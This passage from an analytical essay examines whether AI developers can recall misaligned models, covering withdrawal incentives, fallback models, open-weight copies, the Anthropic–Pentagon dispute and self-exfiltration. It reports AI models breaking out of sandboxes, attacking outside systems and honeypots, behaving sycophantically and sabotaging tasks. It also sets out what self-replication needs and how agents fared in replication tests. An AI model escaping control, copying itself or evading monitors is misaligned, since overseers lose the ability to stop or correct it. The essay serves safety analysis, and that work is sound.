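| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users | Restored the previous version | Yes |
| Long-running research model | A limited group of staff | Paused it, added safeguards, restored access | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No customers | Cancelled the release | No |
| Research model in the break-in | A few staff | Deactivated and encrypted it | No |
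| GPT-5.6 Sol | Customers | Left it in use and updated it in ChatGPT | No |

Holding back a model is easier than recalling one because nobody relies on it yet. Customers who never receive GPT-6.1 Astra carry on as before, whereas those who lose a model they use may have to rebuild their software or stop work. Only withdrawing a model already in use tests whether recall would work as a backstop, and the one example in the table is the withdrawal of a few days' changes to a chatbot's personality. The cases are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes stop an unreleased model, but how likely it is to withdraw a leading product with no close substitute remains largely a matter of judgement.

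### Why a developer might hesitate

In Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, Steve Newman argues that people would probably put off shutting down the AI until it was almost too late. He wrote the essay soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and then, under pressure, took him back. The costs of a shutdown would fall on identifiable people, such as shareholders, employees and customers, while the benefit, a smaller chance of some unknown disaster, would be spread over everybody on Earth. And if the shutdown worked, there would be no disaster to show that it had been necessary.

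Newman compares this with NASA's decision to leave its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached in 2022. Moving the rocket indoors would have meant a long delay, so managers kept persuading themselves that the forecast was good enough, until the storm had become a hurricane and it was too late to move the rocket.

A simple calculation shows how the incentives work. Suppose a developer considers only its own losses. It will withdraw a model when

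p × s × L > C

where p is the chance that the model will do serious harm if it stays in use, L is the size of that harm, s is the share of the harm that the developer would itself bear through lawsuits, fines and lost trade, and C is what a withdrawal would cost it. Take invented figures of $10 billion for the harm, 10% for the developer's share and $200 million for the withdrawal. The developer then acts only if it thinks the chance of harm is above 20%. If it had to bear the whole harm, it would act at 2%. Between these two figures it keeps the model running at other people's risk. It may also ignore some of the losses that a recall would cause its customers, which pushes the other way, though customers can be relied on to complain about those.

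The evidence will often leave p uncertain. In a 2024 post about how developers would react if they caught their own models trying to escape, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted that even such a discovery would settle the matter. He imagines a company whose models already do most of its intellectual work. Staff who wanted to keep using them could reply that models do strange things all the time, and that the one that tried to escape might have been acting out a story from its training data. OpenAI's pause of its long-running model is some evidence against this pessimism, because the company stopped using the model after it broke out of its sandbox. But that model was experimental and used by a limited group of staff, so pausing it was a much smaller sacrifice than the one Shlegeris has in mind.

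Competition raises the cost of withdrawing a model. When the US government ordered Claude Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic's model had been the best available for three days. The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* points out that this left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the best model people could use. A developer that acts alone loses customers to its rivals, and they may not come back. It may also reason that a rival's model is no safer, so a recall would cost it a lot and do little to protect the public. This is sometimes true, so a company that doesn't want to act can easily use it as an excuse.

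Withdrawing a model also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it, and that dependence grows with time. Altman's dismissal caused an uproar, and Newman thinks that switching off an AI built into the world economy would be far worse, perhaps comparable to switching off the internet. If the model is checking card payments for fraud or helping to set doses in a hospital, shutting it down would certainly cause harm, while the disaster it might prevent is only a possibility, so a manager would have good reasons to delay.

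A reader of the essay replied that Newman had drawn the wrong lesson from OpenAI. The reader argued that the board lost because it never gave a convincing reason for dismissing Altman, and that a developer with a real reason to switch off an AI would succeed. This argument has some merit, since customers would probably accept a recall after an obvious attack more readily than one based on a suspicious pattern in the model's internal activity. But by the time the problem is obvious, a good deal of harm may already have happened, and a recall is most valuable before then.

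Even a developer willing to shut down a model may find it awkward to do. Newman imagines an engineer who discovers that GPT-4 is preparing to copy itself across the internet. The engineer would have to stop ChatGPT, several separate services for programmers, experimental versions inside the company, and the copies that Microsoft ran for its own customers. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, then accidentally switched it back on during testing a week later. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when it found a leftover version of its research model after it had stopped using the other versions.

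Newman would give the decision to an independent body, probably a public one, with a role like that of the range safety officer who can destroy a rocket that goes off course. The body would need clear criteria set in advance and a rehearsed shutdown procedure. Newman still considers shutdown an "extremely questionable safety plan", because a rogue AI might move too fast or hide too well. In the calculation, an outside body helps because it does not bear C. But it will usually know less about the model than the developer does, and angry customers will complain to it too.

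OpenAI's newer products avoid part of the problem by automatically stopping individual tasks, so nobody has to decide whether one doubtful task justifies disrupting the whole business. A monitor checks the reasoning and actions of Astra-class models and can stop a task that seems unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before the task continues, while for customers who connect their own software the task ends. This works only for behaviour the monitor can recognise, and it leaves the faulty model in use.

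### Keeping a weaker model ready

A developer would find it easier to withdraw a model if customers had a replacement. The developer could keep an older, weaker and more trustworthy model ready to take over.

Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to check card payments for fraud, and the developer finds signs that the model has started letting certain criminals through. The developer sends the bank's requests to an older model, using prompts it has already adapted and tested. The older model catches less fraud, so the bank brings in staff to check doubtful payments by hand. When the developer has fixed the fault, it switches the bank back.

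The preparation costs money because somebody has to keep enough computing power free, test the older model in each important use, and work out how long each service can run without any model. A student can wait a day for a tutor, but a factory machine may need a replacement model within seconds. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o, although that version had been running only days before. Since the developer would pay for this preparation and the public would get much of the benefit, regulators may have to require it, as they do with backup power.

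Suppose the fallback in the earlier example preserves three quarters of the value that a full withdrawal would destroy. The cost of acting drops from $200 million to $50 million, so the developer acts when the chance of harm exceeds 5% instead of 20%. A good fallback can therefore raise the chance that the developer acts by as much as a large increase in its liability would.

The calculation changes if the fallback has the same fault. The developer may have trained both models on much the same data with the same rewards, and may have missed the problem in the older one because nobody was looking for it. If there is an 80% chance that the fallback shares the fault and would do the same harm, switching to it prevents only a fifth of the expected harm. Switching is then worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 25%, but a complete shutdown is already worthwhile above 20%, so the developer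 has no reason to switch to the fallback.

An older model is not always safer. Going back would have helped with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse than its predecessor. But if OpenAI had needed to withdraw GPT-6 Astra in early September, the obvious replacement would have been GPT-5.6 Sol, which attacked the honeypots in more than half of its tests. Sol is less skilled at hacking, which limits the damage it can do, but it had been skilled enough to take part in the break-in. OpenAI had also discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before the bad GPT-4o update, so the version it restored was probably sycophantic as well, though less so.

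A developer can reduce this risk by testing the fallback for the fault before sending it any traffic. This works for sycophancy or attacks on honeypots, but much less well for a hidden goal that the developer discovered by luck, because the older model might pass the same tests the newer one passed. A model from another company, or ordinary software with people checking its results, is less likely to share a fault that came from one company's training methods. Using another company's model would mean sending customers to a competitor, which few developers will want to arrange in advance.

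Older models also make worse fallbacks. If a developer came to suspect a training method it had used for five years, the last model it could trust would be five years old. By then, many customers would rely on capabilities that model lacks, so switching to it would disrupt their work almost as much as a shutdown.

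## Copies of a model that customers hold

A developer can switch off only the copies of a model that it controls, even if it wants to withdraw the model and has a replacement ready. Other copies may run on machines owned by a cloud company, a customer or a stranger. Where a copy runs also affects who notices when it misbehaves and who can replace it with a repaired version.

### Four ways to hold a copy

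| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Who can see what it does | Who can update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | The developer | The developer, as far as its agreements with customers allow | The developer |
| A partner's cloud | The cloud company, and the developer if their arrangement gives it the power | The cloud company or the customer, and the developer if they share records | The developer supplies a new version and the cloud company installs it |
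| A customer's isolated network | The customer | The customer | The developer supplies a new version and the customer decides whether to install it |
| Open weights | Each holder, for its own copy | Each holder, for its own copy | Each holder, for its own copy |

A recall from a partner's cloud can be almost as quick as one from the developer's own servers, because the cloud company can also end everyone's access centrally. But the cloud company has to agree that the fault is serious, and it loses revenue too. When a customer runs the model on an isolated network, the developer can only ask the customer to stop. Often the developer can't even do that for a model with open weights, because it doesn't know who is running it.

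OpenAI has released both models that it hosts itself and models whose weights anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI reversed within days, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which it could not have taken back. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. That figure doesn't show how many copies were in use, since one user may download the model repeatedly and another may copy it to a hundred machines.

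A developer could try to keep some control through a licence that obliges holders to stop using the model on request. But this would work only if each holder obeyed or a court in the holder's country enforced the licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Chinese users allegedly put Meta's open-weight models to military use although the licence prohibited it, and concludes that open weights have "no undo button".

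### Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

The best-documented case of a customer-held copy is Claude at the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

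The lawsuits that followed showed that Anthropic had little control over these copies. It supplies the model to the department or to a main contractor and takes no part in running it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government did not dispute that after deployment Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. Anthropic also cannot read the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The two prohibited uses were terms in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them.

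To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, because it cannot send a small update as a software company might. The old model stays unchanged until the cloud providers and the department have tested the new one and the department allows the replacement.

Much of this account comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector business, and the company had an interest in showing that it could not interfere. But the government had a strong reason to contest the account and could inspect its own systems.

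The government's position changed during the case. In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. On 17 March he told the court that this was "reasonably likely". In a second declaration a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. At a hearing the same day, according to S&P Global, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter Claude once it was on government systems. The government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the department's consent, though it said an audit was under way. Newsday reported that Anthropic repeated its position in an April filing to the federal appeals court in Washington.

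By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that the real threat was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic might supply a new version with hidden harmful behaviour. This is a kind of secret loyalty, with the developer as the attacker. The department tests each new version, but a backdoor with a rare trigger could pass those tests. This risk applies to every supplier of AI models, however. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and Judge Rita Lin found no basis for suspecting Anthropic in particular of planning sabotage.

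This arrangement leaves the customer responsible for all three steps of protecting against misalignment. Suppose Anthropic tested its own copy of a Claude Gov model and found that it sabotaged certain tasks. Anthropic could warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, but it could not find out whether the Pentagon's copy had sabotaged anything on the classified network or prevent future sabotage there. The Pentagon has the staff and money to investigate, but many other customers with their own copies don't.

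The government's removal of Claude gives some idea of how long a customer might take to remove a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and that the Treasury had removed the models from its systems by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its own units up to 180 days. It could probably have switched Claude off much sooner in an emergency, but it was not ready to do without it. It required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months even though it had called the product a danger to national security, a contradiction that Anthropic pointed out in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

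One advantage of an isolated network is that a misaligned model can reach fewer outside systems from it than from the developer's own servers. The isolation that blocks Anthropic's access may also contain a misbehaving Claude.

### Where the case stands

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin set aside one designation on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one.

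The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's lack of a remote kill switch did not settle the matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". A customer can refuse an update, but refusing all of them will leave it with an outdated model.

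The majority also held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive. The law covers a supplier that might manipulate a product to deny its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "deny" to mean only declining to grant or allow something. CCIA is a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, but it quotes the ruling directly. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

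On the majority's reading, a developer that could recall a model from the Pentagon might be a supply chain risk even if it meant to do so only in response to a dangerous fault. The court did not have to decide this, since Anthropic had no such power. But a company that wants defence contracts now has a reason not to build the ability to recall its models.

Some of the judges' concerns were about the model as well as the company. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If he is right, the department has even more need for help from the people who trained the model when something goes wrong.

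On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force for now.

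### The memorandum against vendor kill switches

In June 2026 the US government turned the Pentagon's objection into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system their personnel depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

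The rule is meant to protect soldiers who rely on a model in combat and could die if the vendor switched it off, whether because of a contract dispute, a hacked account or a mistaken safety alarm. But the vendor would use the same switch to stop a misaligned model, so a customer that removes the switch to prevent these shutdowns also loses that protection.

The wording may allow a vendor to keep a switch that works only with the government's consent. It does if the phrase about approval applies to the whole list, but not if the phrase applies only to modifying the system. The first reading is more natural, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* adopts it. A shutdown that needed both sides' consent would protect the military from its vendor, but it would be slower than one that either side could order alone.

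The memorandum also calls for "controllable" systems, which it defines as ones whose operation people can monitor and correct. So it keeps the idea of a deployment correction and makes the government responsible for it. This could work well if vendors had to report faults promptly and the agencies had rehearsed their response, but the unclassified text sets out no such procedure.

The policy does not protect civilian customers. In the same month, the government had Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 for hundreds of millions of people in a single evening. Krikorian points out that this was much like the sudden shutdowns that the memorandum forbids vendors to impose on the military.

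### California's attempt to require a shutdown

California's legislature had earlier tried to require developers to be able to shut down their models. Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to set up a way to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

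In an early version of the bill, the shutdown duty referred to all copies of a model and everything derived from it. Developers of open models feared that they would have to switch off copies on other people's computers, which is impossible. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, narrowed the duty. In the final version, a full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and shutting down any copies and derivatives "controlled by" a developer. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

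The narrower duty was realistic, but it did not cover the copies that were hardest to deal with. A company that had published its weights could have met the shutdown requirement in full by switching off its own servers after discovering a fault, even while thousands of downloaded copies kept running. The bill dealt with that danger elsewhere, by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, so the main safeguard for open weights was the decision whether to publish them.

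Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. California's narrower 2025 law, Senate Bill 53, has no shutdown requirement. The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act revives the idea, again mainly for models that companies host.

### Holders with a reason to stop

Even if a developer can't take back a copy of a model that a customer holds, a warning may persuade the customer to stop using it, and this is more likely to work when the problem is misalignment than when it is misuse. An extortionist who keeps a copy to write ransomware wants the model for its dangerous capabilities, so a public warning about them may make it more attractive to him. A hospital that runs the same model to summarise patients' records doesn't want the model to pursue goals of its own. If the hospital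 learns that the model sometimes falsifies the summaries, it has good reason to switch the model off.

A warning from the developer of a misaligned model may therefore achieve much of what a recall would. Car recalls work this way. The manufacturer cannot disable a car it has sold, but it can tell the owner that the brakes may fail. Özcan and colleagues note that the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models similarly encourages developers to tell downstream users about risks, because open models are hard to monitor after release.

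Cooperation also makes milder remedies possible. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable a filter the developer supplies with them. This makes filters nearly useless against a determined criminal. But the hospital has no reason to disable a filter that catches false summaries, and it might install one within hours of a warning while looking for another model.

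Open weights may even help people discover the fault, since outside researchers can study the model, as they did with DeepSeek's R1. They can publish evidence of any problem they find, and other holders can check it on their own copies.

Holders have less reason to act on a recall when the fault harms somebody else. Drivers have much less reason to fix excess pollution than bad brakes, especially if the repair would make the car slower. Likewise, a business might tolerate an agent that does its accounts perfectly but occasionally breaks into other companies' computers to get the figures. Some faults even please the holder, as GPT-4o's sycophancy pleased many users. A warning therefore works best when the model harms the people who run it, and getting holders to act would depend more on law or liability when it harms outsiders.

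The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was a very public warning about a model. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express fear, confusion or doubt, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars switched to a rival model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. So a warning can change customers' behaviour without anyone switching the model off centrally. But many of these customers were afraid of losing government business, which a developer's safety notice would not put at risk, and Lin later found that the warning had no sound basis.

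### Holders a warning would miss

The first difficulty in recalling an open-weight model is reaching the holders, because the developer has no list of them like the registration records that carmakers can usually use to find owners. The developer can post a notice on the download page and rely on the press, but a company that downloaded the file a year ago may never look at the page again, and the engineer who installed the model may have left. A customer that received its copy under a contract is much easier to reach.

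Other holders will hear the warning and not believe it. The fault may never have appeared in their own work, particularly if it depends on a rare trigger. They may also suspect the motives of whoever issues the warning. If an American company announces that a popular Chinese model is dangerous, users will reasonably ask whether it is trying to sell them a replacement. Unfounded warnings from a government give holders less reason to trust the next one. Evidence that holders can reproduce on their own machines would help, although for some faults the same evidence would show criminals how to trigger the misbehaviour.

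Holders may believe the warning and still depend on the model. A company could stop its copy in minutes if it accepted an outage. An orderly replacement takes much longer, because the company has to find every use of the model, test a substitute and keep its services running. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude.

Many businesses would probably keep a suspect model running for months while they replaced it, rather than accept an outage. They might reduce the danger in the meantime by cutting off its internet access or having staff check its work.

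Modified versions are perhaps the hardest case. People fine-tune open models, merge them, rename them and pass them on, often across borders. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. A business may buy software that contains a modified model without knowing which original it came from, and so not realise that a warning applies to it. Casper and colleagues list tracing models' origins among the unsolved technical problems.

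Even a holder who knows where the model came from may not know whether the fault is still there, because fine-tuning could have removed it, hidden it or left it untouched. Fine-tuning can also create new faults. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect this. The original developer could not warn anyone about a fault that exists only in somebody else's version.

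These losses add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 businesses run a misaligned open model and its developer publishes a warning:

- 800 of them hear it;
- 720 of those realise that it applies to their copy;
- 576 of those believe it;
- 432 of those are willing to do without the model.

The warning stops 43% of the copies, even though at least three quarters of the remaining holders do what the developer hopes at each step. Recalling a hosted model would stop all of them. If the 1,000 holders were extortionists, almost none would stop. For a model on a few customers' isolated networks, the first two steps would hardly matter, and the result would depend mainly on whether those customers were willing to give up the model.

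### How much harm the remaining copies can do

In the example, 568 copies keep running. If the model is a chatbot that gives slightly biased advice, each copy harms mainly its own users. If the holders are also of similar size, stopping 43% of the copies prevents about 43% of the remaining harm, and a few forgotten copies would add little.

The number of copies matters in a different way if each has a small chance of causing a disaster. Suppose the copies behave independently and each has the same chance of doing so within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is

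1 − (1 − q)^n

where q is the yearly chance for a single copy and n is the number of copies. The table compares no warning, the warning in the example, and a much more successful one that leaves only 50 copies.

| Invented yearly chance per copy | 1,000 copies | 568 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 43% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 39% |

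When each copy is unlikely to cause a disaster, a warning lowers the total risk almost in proportion to the number of copies it stops. As the chance per copy rises, the same warning has less effect. In the bottom row, persuading 432 businesses to stop makes almost no difference, and even a warning that reaches nearly everybody leaves a large risk.

Copies of one model share the same fault, so they are not really independent. If a single event, such as a date or a news story, would set off all of them, a disaster that requires only one copy is about as likely with 50 copies as with 1,000. A disaster that requires many copies acting together becomes less likely as the number of copies falls, so warnings that reduce that number do more to prevent disasters of this kind.

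The harm also depends on what a model can do with the computing power available to its holder. A model that is good at hacking needs many attempts to break into a well-defended network, so one copy on an office server can do less than thousands in a data centre. Defenders can also block its attacks and look for the machine it runs on. A few surviving copies of such a model would do serious but limited harm, similar to that of a few more criminal gangs. A model that can design a dangerous pathogen needs little computing power to produce one set of instructions, though someone would still have to make the pathogen. If a model could also copy itself to new machines, the number of copies left after a warning would be a poor predictor of the number a month later.

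A warning can do much of what a recall would for models at the lower levels, but very little of it for a model that could cause a catastrophe from a single machine. A developer has to judge which kind of model it has before publishing the weights, and that judgment can become wrong as users find ways to get more capability out of the same weights. A few forgotten copies that posed no great danger at first may become dangerous years later, when the developer knows even less about who has them.

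## Models that copy themselves out of the developer's reach

Customers hold copies of a model because the developer supplied them or published the weights. A misaligned model might also self-exfiltrate, copying its own weights to outside computers. If the developer then withdrew every copy it hosts, the exfiltrated copy could keep running. A public warning may not stop it either, because the owner of the computer may not know the model is there.

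### What counts as an escape

People sometimes say a model has escaped when an agent has only reached an outside system. According to OpenAI, the agents in the July 2026 break-in attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's test environment. An agent like this needs new output from the model's weights for every step, so it stops when the developer stops the model. Ordinary programs it installed elsewhere may keep running, but they can't make new plans.

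An agent might also copy its instructions and notes to a rented machine and keep sending requests to the hosted model through a paid account. The developer can end this by closing the account or withdrawing the model, unless the agent's software can switch to an open-weight model.

When someone steals a model, the developer is in the same position as after self-exfiltration, because a copy is running on somebody else's machine. But a thief usually wants the model for its abilities, so the main danger is misuse. If the model is also misaligned, the thief faces that danger too, probably without knowing it.

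An unauthorised copy can also run inside the developer's data centre. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* describes how people could start an unauthorised copy too. Hackers who broke into a laboratory but could not get the weights out could run the model on the laboratory's machines and use it from outside, which would give them most of the benefits of a stolen copy.

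| What has happened | Where the weights run | Does shutting down the developer's machines end it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has reached outside systems | Developer's machines | Yes, apart from ordinary programs it left behind |
| An unauthorised copy is running internally | Developer's machines | Yes, if the shutdown includes the machines it is using |
| People have stolen the weights | Thieves' machines | No |
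| The model has exfiltrated itself | Machines outside the developer's control | No |

An unauthorised internal copy could use computing power meant for research or training, so shutting down the public service would not stop it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and its later report on Claude Mythos Preview both treat self-exfiltration and a persistent rogue internal deployment as separate pathways to harm.

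### What an escaped model would need

To escape and keep running, a model would need access to its weights, a way to copy them out, computing power, money and a way to stay hidden. A model that serves customers does not normally have access to its own weights. Agents that do research inside the company work on systems closer to the weights, which is one reason internal use worries people who study self-exfiltration.

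To copy itself, a model has to transfer its weights, which are a large file. One terabyte, or eight trillion bits, takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second and a little over 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. The largest models are probably bigger than this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some frontier models may have more than five trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is at least five terabytes, which would take at least five times as long.

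Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expected moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network to create a lot of suspicious traffic. A developer can slow the transfer further by limiting outgoing traffic. Monitoring and traffic limits help only if somebody reacts in time. OpenAI took nine days to recognise what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and at either of the speeds above, a one-terabyte file would have left the network within the first day.

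The copied weights need machines with enough memory to run them. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so the escaped copy would have to rent it, take it over, or find someone willing to provide it. Renting costs money, and taking over machines means hiding from their owners. The copy also has to stay hidden for as long as it runs. A cloud company may look into an unpaid bill, and the owner of a hacked server may investigate why it has become slow.

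Failing at any one of these steps would stop the escape or end it early. But the steps require some of the same skills, so a model that is good at hacking and deception is more likely to manage several of them.

### Tests of self-replication

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examines what could happen after AI agents escaped their developer's control. It found no decisive barrier to the agents multiplying to the point where they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. The agents could pay for computing power through fraud and spread themselves over many small sites that the authorities would struggle to find. The analysis relied on estimates and did not show that any model of the time could do these things.

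In 2025, AISI tested the separate skills with *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks covered obtaining money and computing power, getting weights out of a system, setting up a copy, and keeping it running. AISI gave each of five models ten attempts at each task. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups when AISI counted only the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computing power from cloud companies and get weights out of systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

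By May 2026, researchers could test much of the process from start to finish. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested whether an agent could break into another computer on a test network and start a working model there, with a copy of its own instructions and software. A successful copy could then repeat the process on the next machine.

| Model acting as the agent | Weights it copied | Success rate |
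|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |

Qwen is a Chinese family of open-weight models, so the agents running on it could copy themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen instead. The highest score therefore measures skill at breaking in and setting up a model, not at stealing a closely guarded file. Palisade also told the agents to replicate, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would try without being told to. Still, the success rate rose quickly from about 5% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

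A misaligned hosted model that could not reach its own weights might still install an open-weight model on outside machines and give it the same instructions. Recalling the hosted model would leave those copies running. They would be less capable but might be able to continue the harm, and better security around the developer's own weights would not prevent this.

Anthropic has studied whether such replicas would need a data centre. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to run the model, but together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes.

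In a second experiment, the agent started on one of eight simulated devices and had to spread to the others. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that GLM-5.2 reached seven in the remaining trial and was spreading a model with eight billion parameters. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. When small models left notes for later copies, their success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

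Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the prompts had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Because no password was required, the test provides very little evidence of how often an agent could get into a real device. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman accept that their results are an upper bound, and quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The experiment is better evidence about the stage after the break-in, when the agent has to get a model working on unfamiliar hardware. In a separate test, a model with nine billion parameters did this on eight of nine types of hardware.

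The smallest models are still unreliable. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls some of the lights at home and gave it a list of three devices it could use. The model issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

For METR's 2026 report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that in February and March the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust, so a determined effort by the company would probably have ended them. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

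The companies could leave the exercise without public notice before they approved any of their private information for publication, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims. The companies' influence is therefore unlikely to have led METR to exaggerate its finding about small deployments. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

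No model is publicly known to have taken its own weights off its developer's machines outside a test. The Guardian made this point in a May 2026 headline, *‘No one has done this in the wild’*, and no confirmed case appears to have become public since. However, a successful escape would go unnoticed, so the absence of known cases is stronger evidence that clumsy models haven't escaped than that skilled ones haven't.

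### Why recall may fail when it matters most

The main objection to recall as a backstop is that it fails against the models for which it is most needed. A model needs to be good at hacking, planning and concealment to do catastrophic harm against human opposition. The same skills would help it copy itself elsewhere before its developer ordered a recall. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warns in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that a rogue AI may soon be impossible to stop, because it could spread its weights across thousands of machines.

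Redwood Research gives a reason to expect a model to escape before it causes a catastrophe. Causing a catastrophe seems fundamentally hard because it takes either a few wildly superhuman actions or many lesser ones, while starting a rogue deployment, a copy of the model that escapes ordinary controls, seems fundamentally easy. If so, most models that could cause a catastrophe could already have started a rogue deployment. A model that expects a recall would also have a reason to start one early, since a recall would prevent it from pursuing its goal.

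The objection holds only if the misaligned model can escape, it does so before the recall, and the escaped copy can carry on most of the harm. The table uses invented numbers to show how much harm a recall prevents for models of different ability, assuming that the developer always orders the recall and, for now, that the third condition is always met.

| Model's ability | Harm without a recall | Chance of escape before the recall | Harm the recall prevents |
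|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| Middling | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| High | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |

The recall prevents 99% of the expected harm from the weakest model but only 5% from the strongest, so in that sense the objection is right. But the recall prevents far more total harm from the strongest model (bottom row) than from either of the others, because that model's expected harm is so much larger. A safeguard that works one time in twenty against a catastrophe is worth keeping, but releasing the model because of that safeguard would be a worse mistake than discarding it.

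### Models that fall short of escape

One reply is that many misaligned models will be unable to escape or will not try. For example, OpenAI replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and the model did not resist. A model can also do a lot of damage without the skills needed to escape. If a hosted model gives millions of people slightly biased advice, the harm comes from its wide use and ends when the developer withdraws it.

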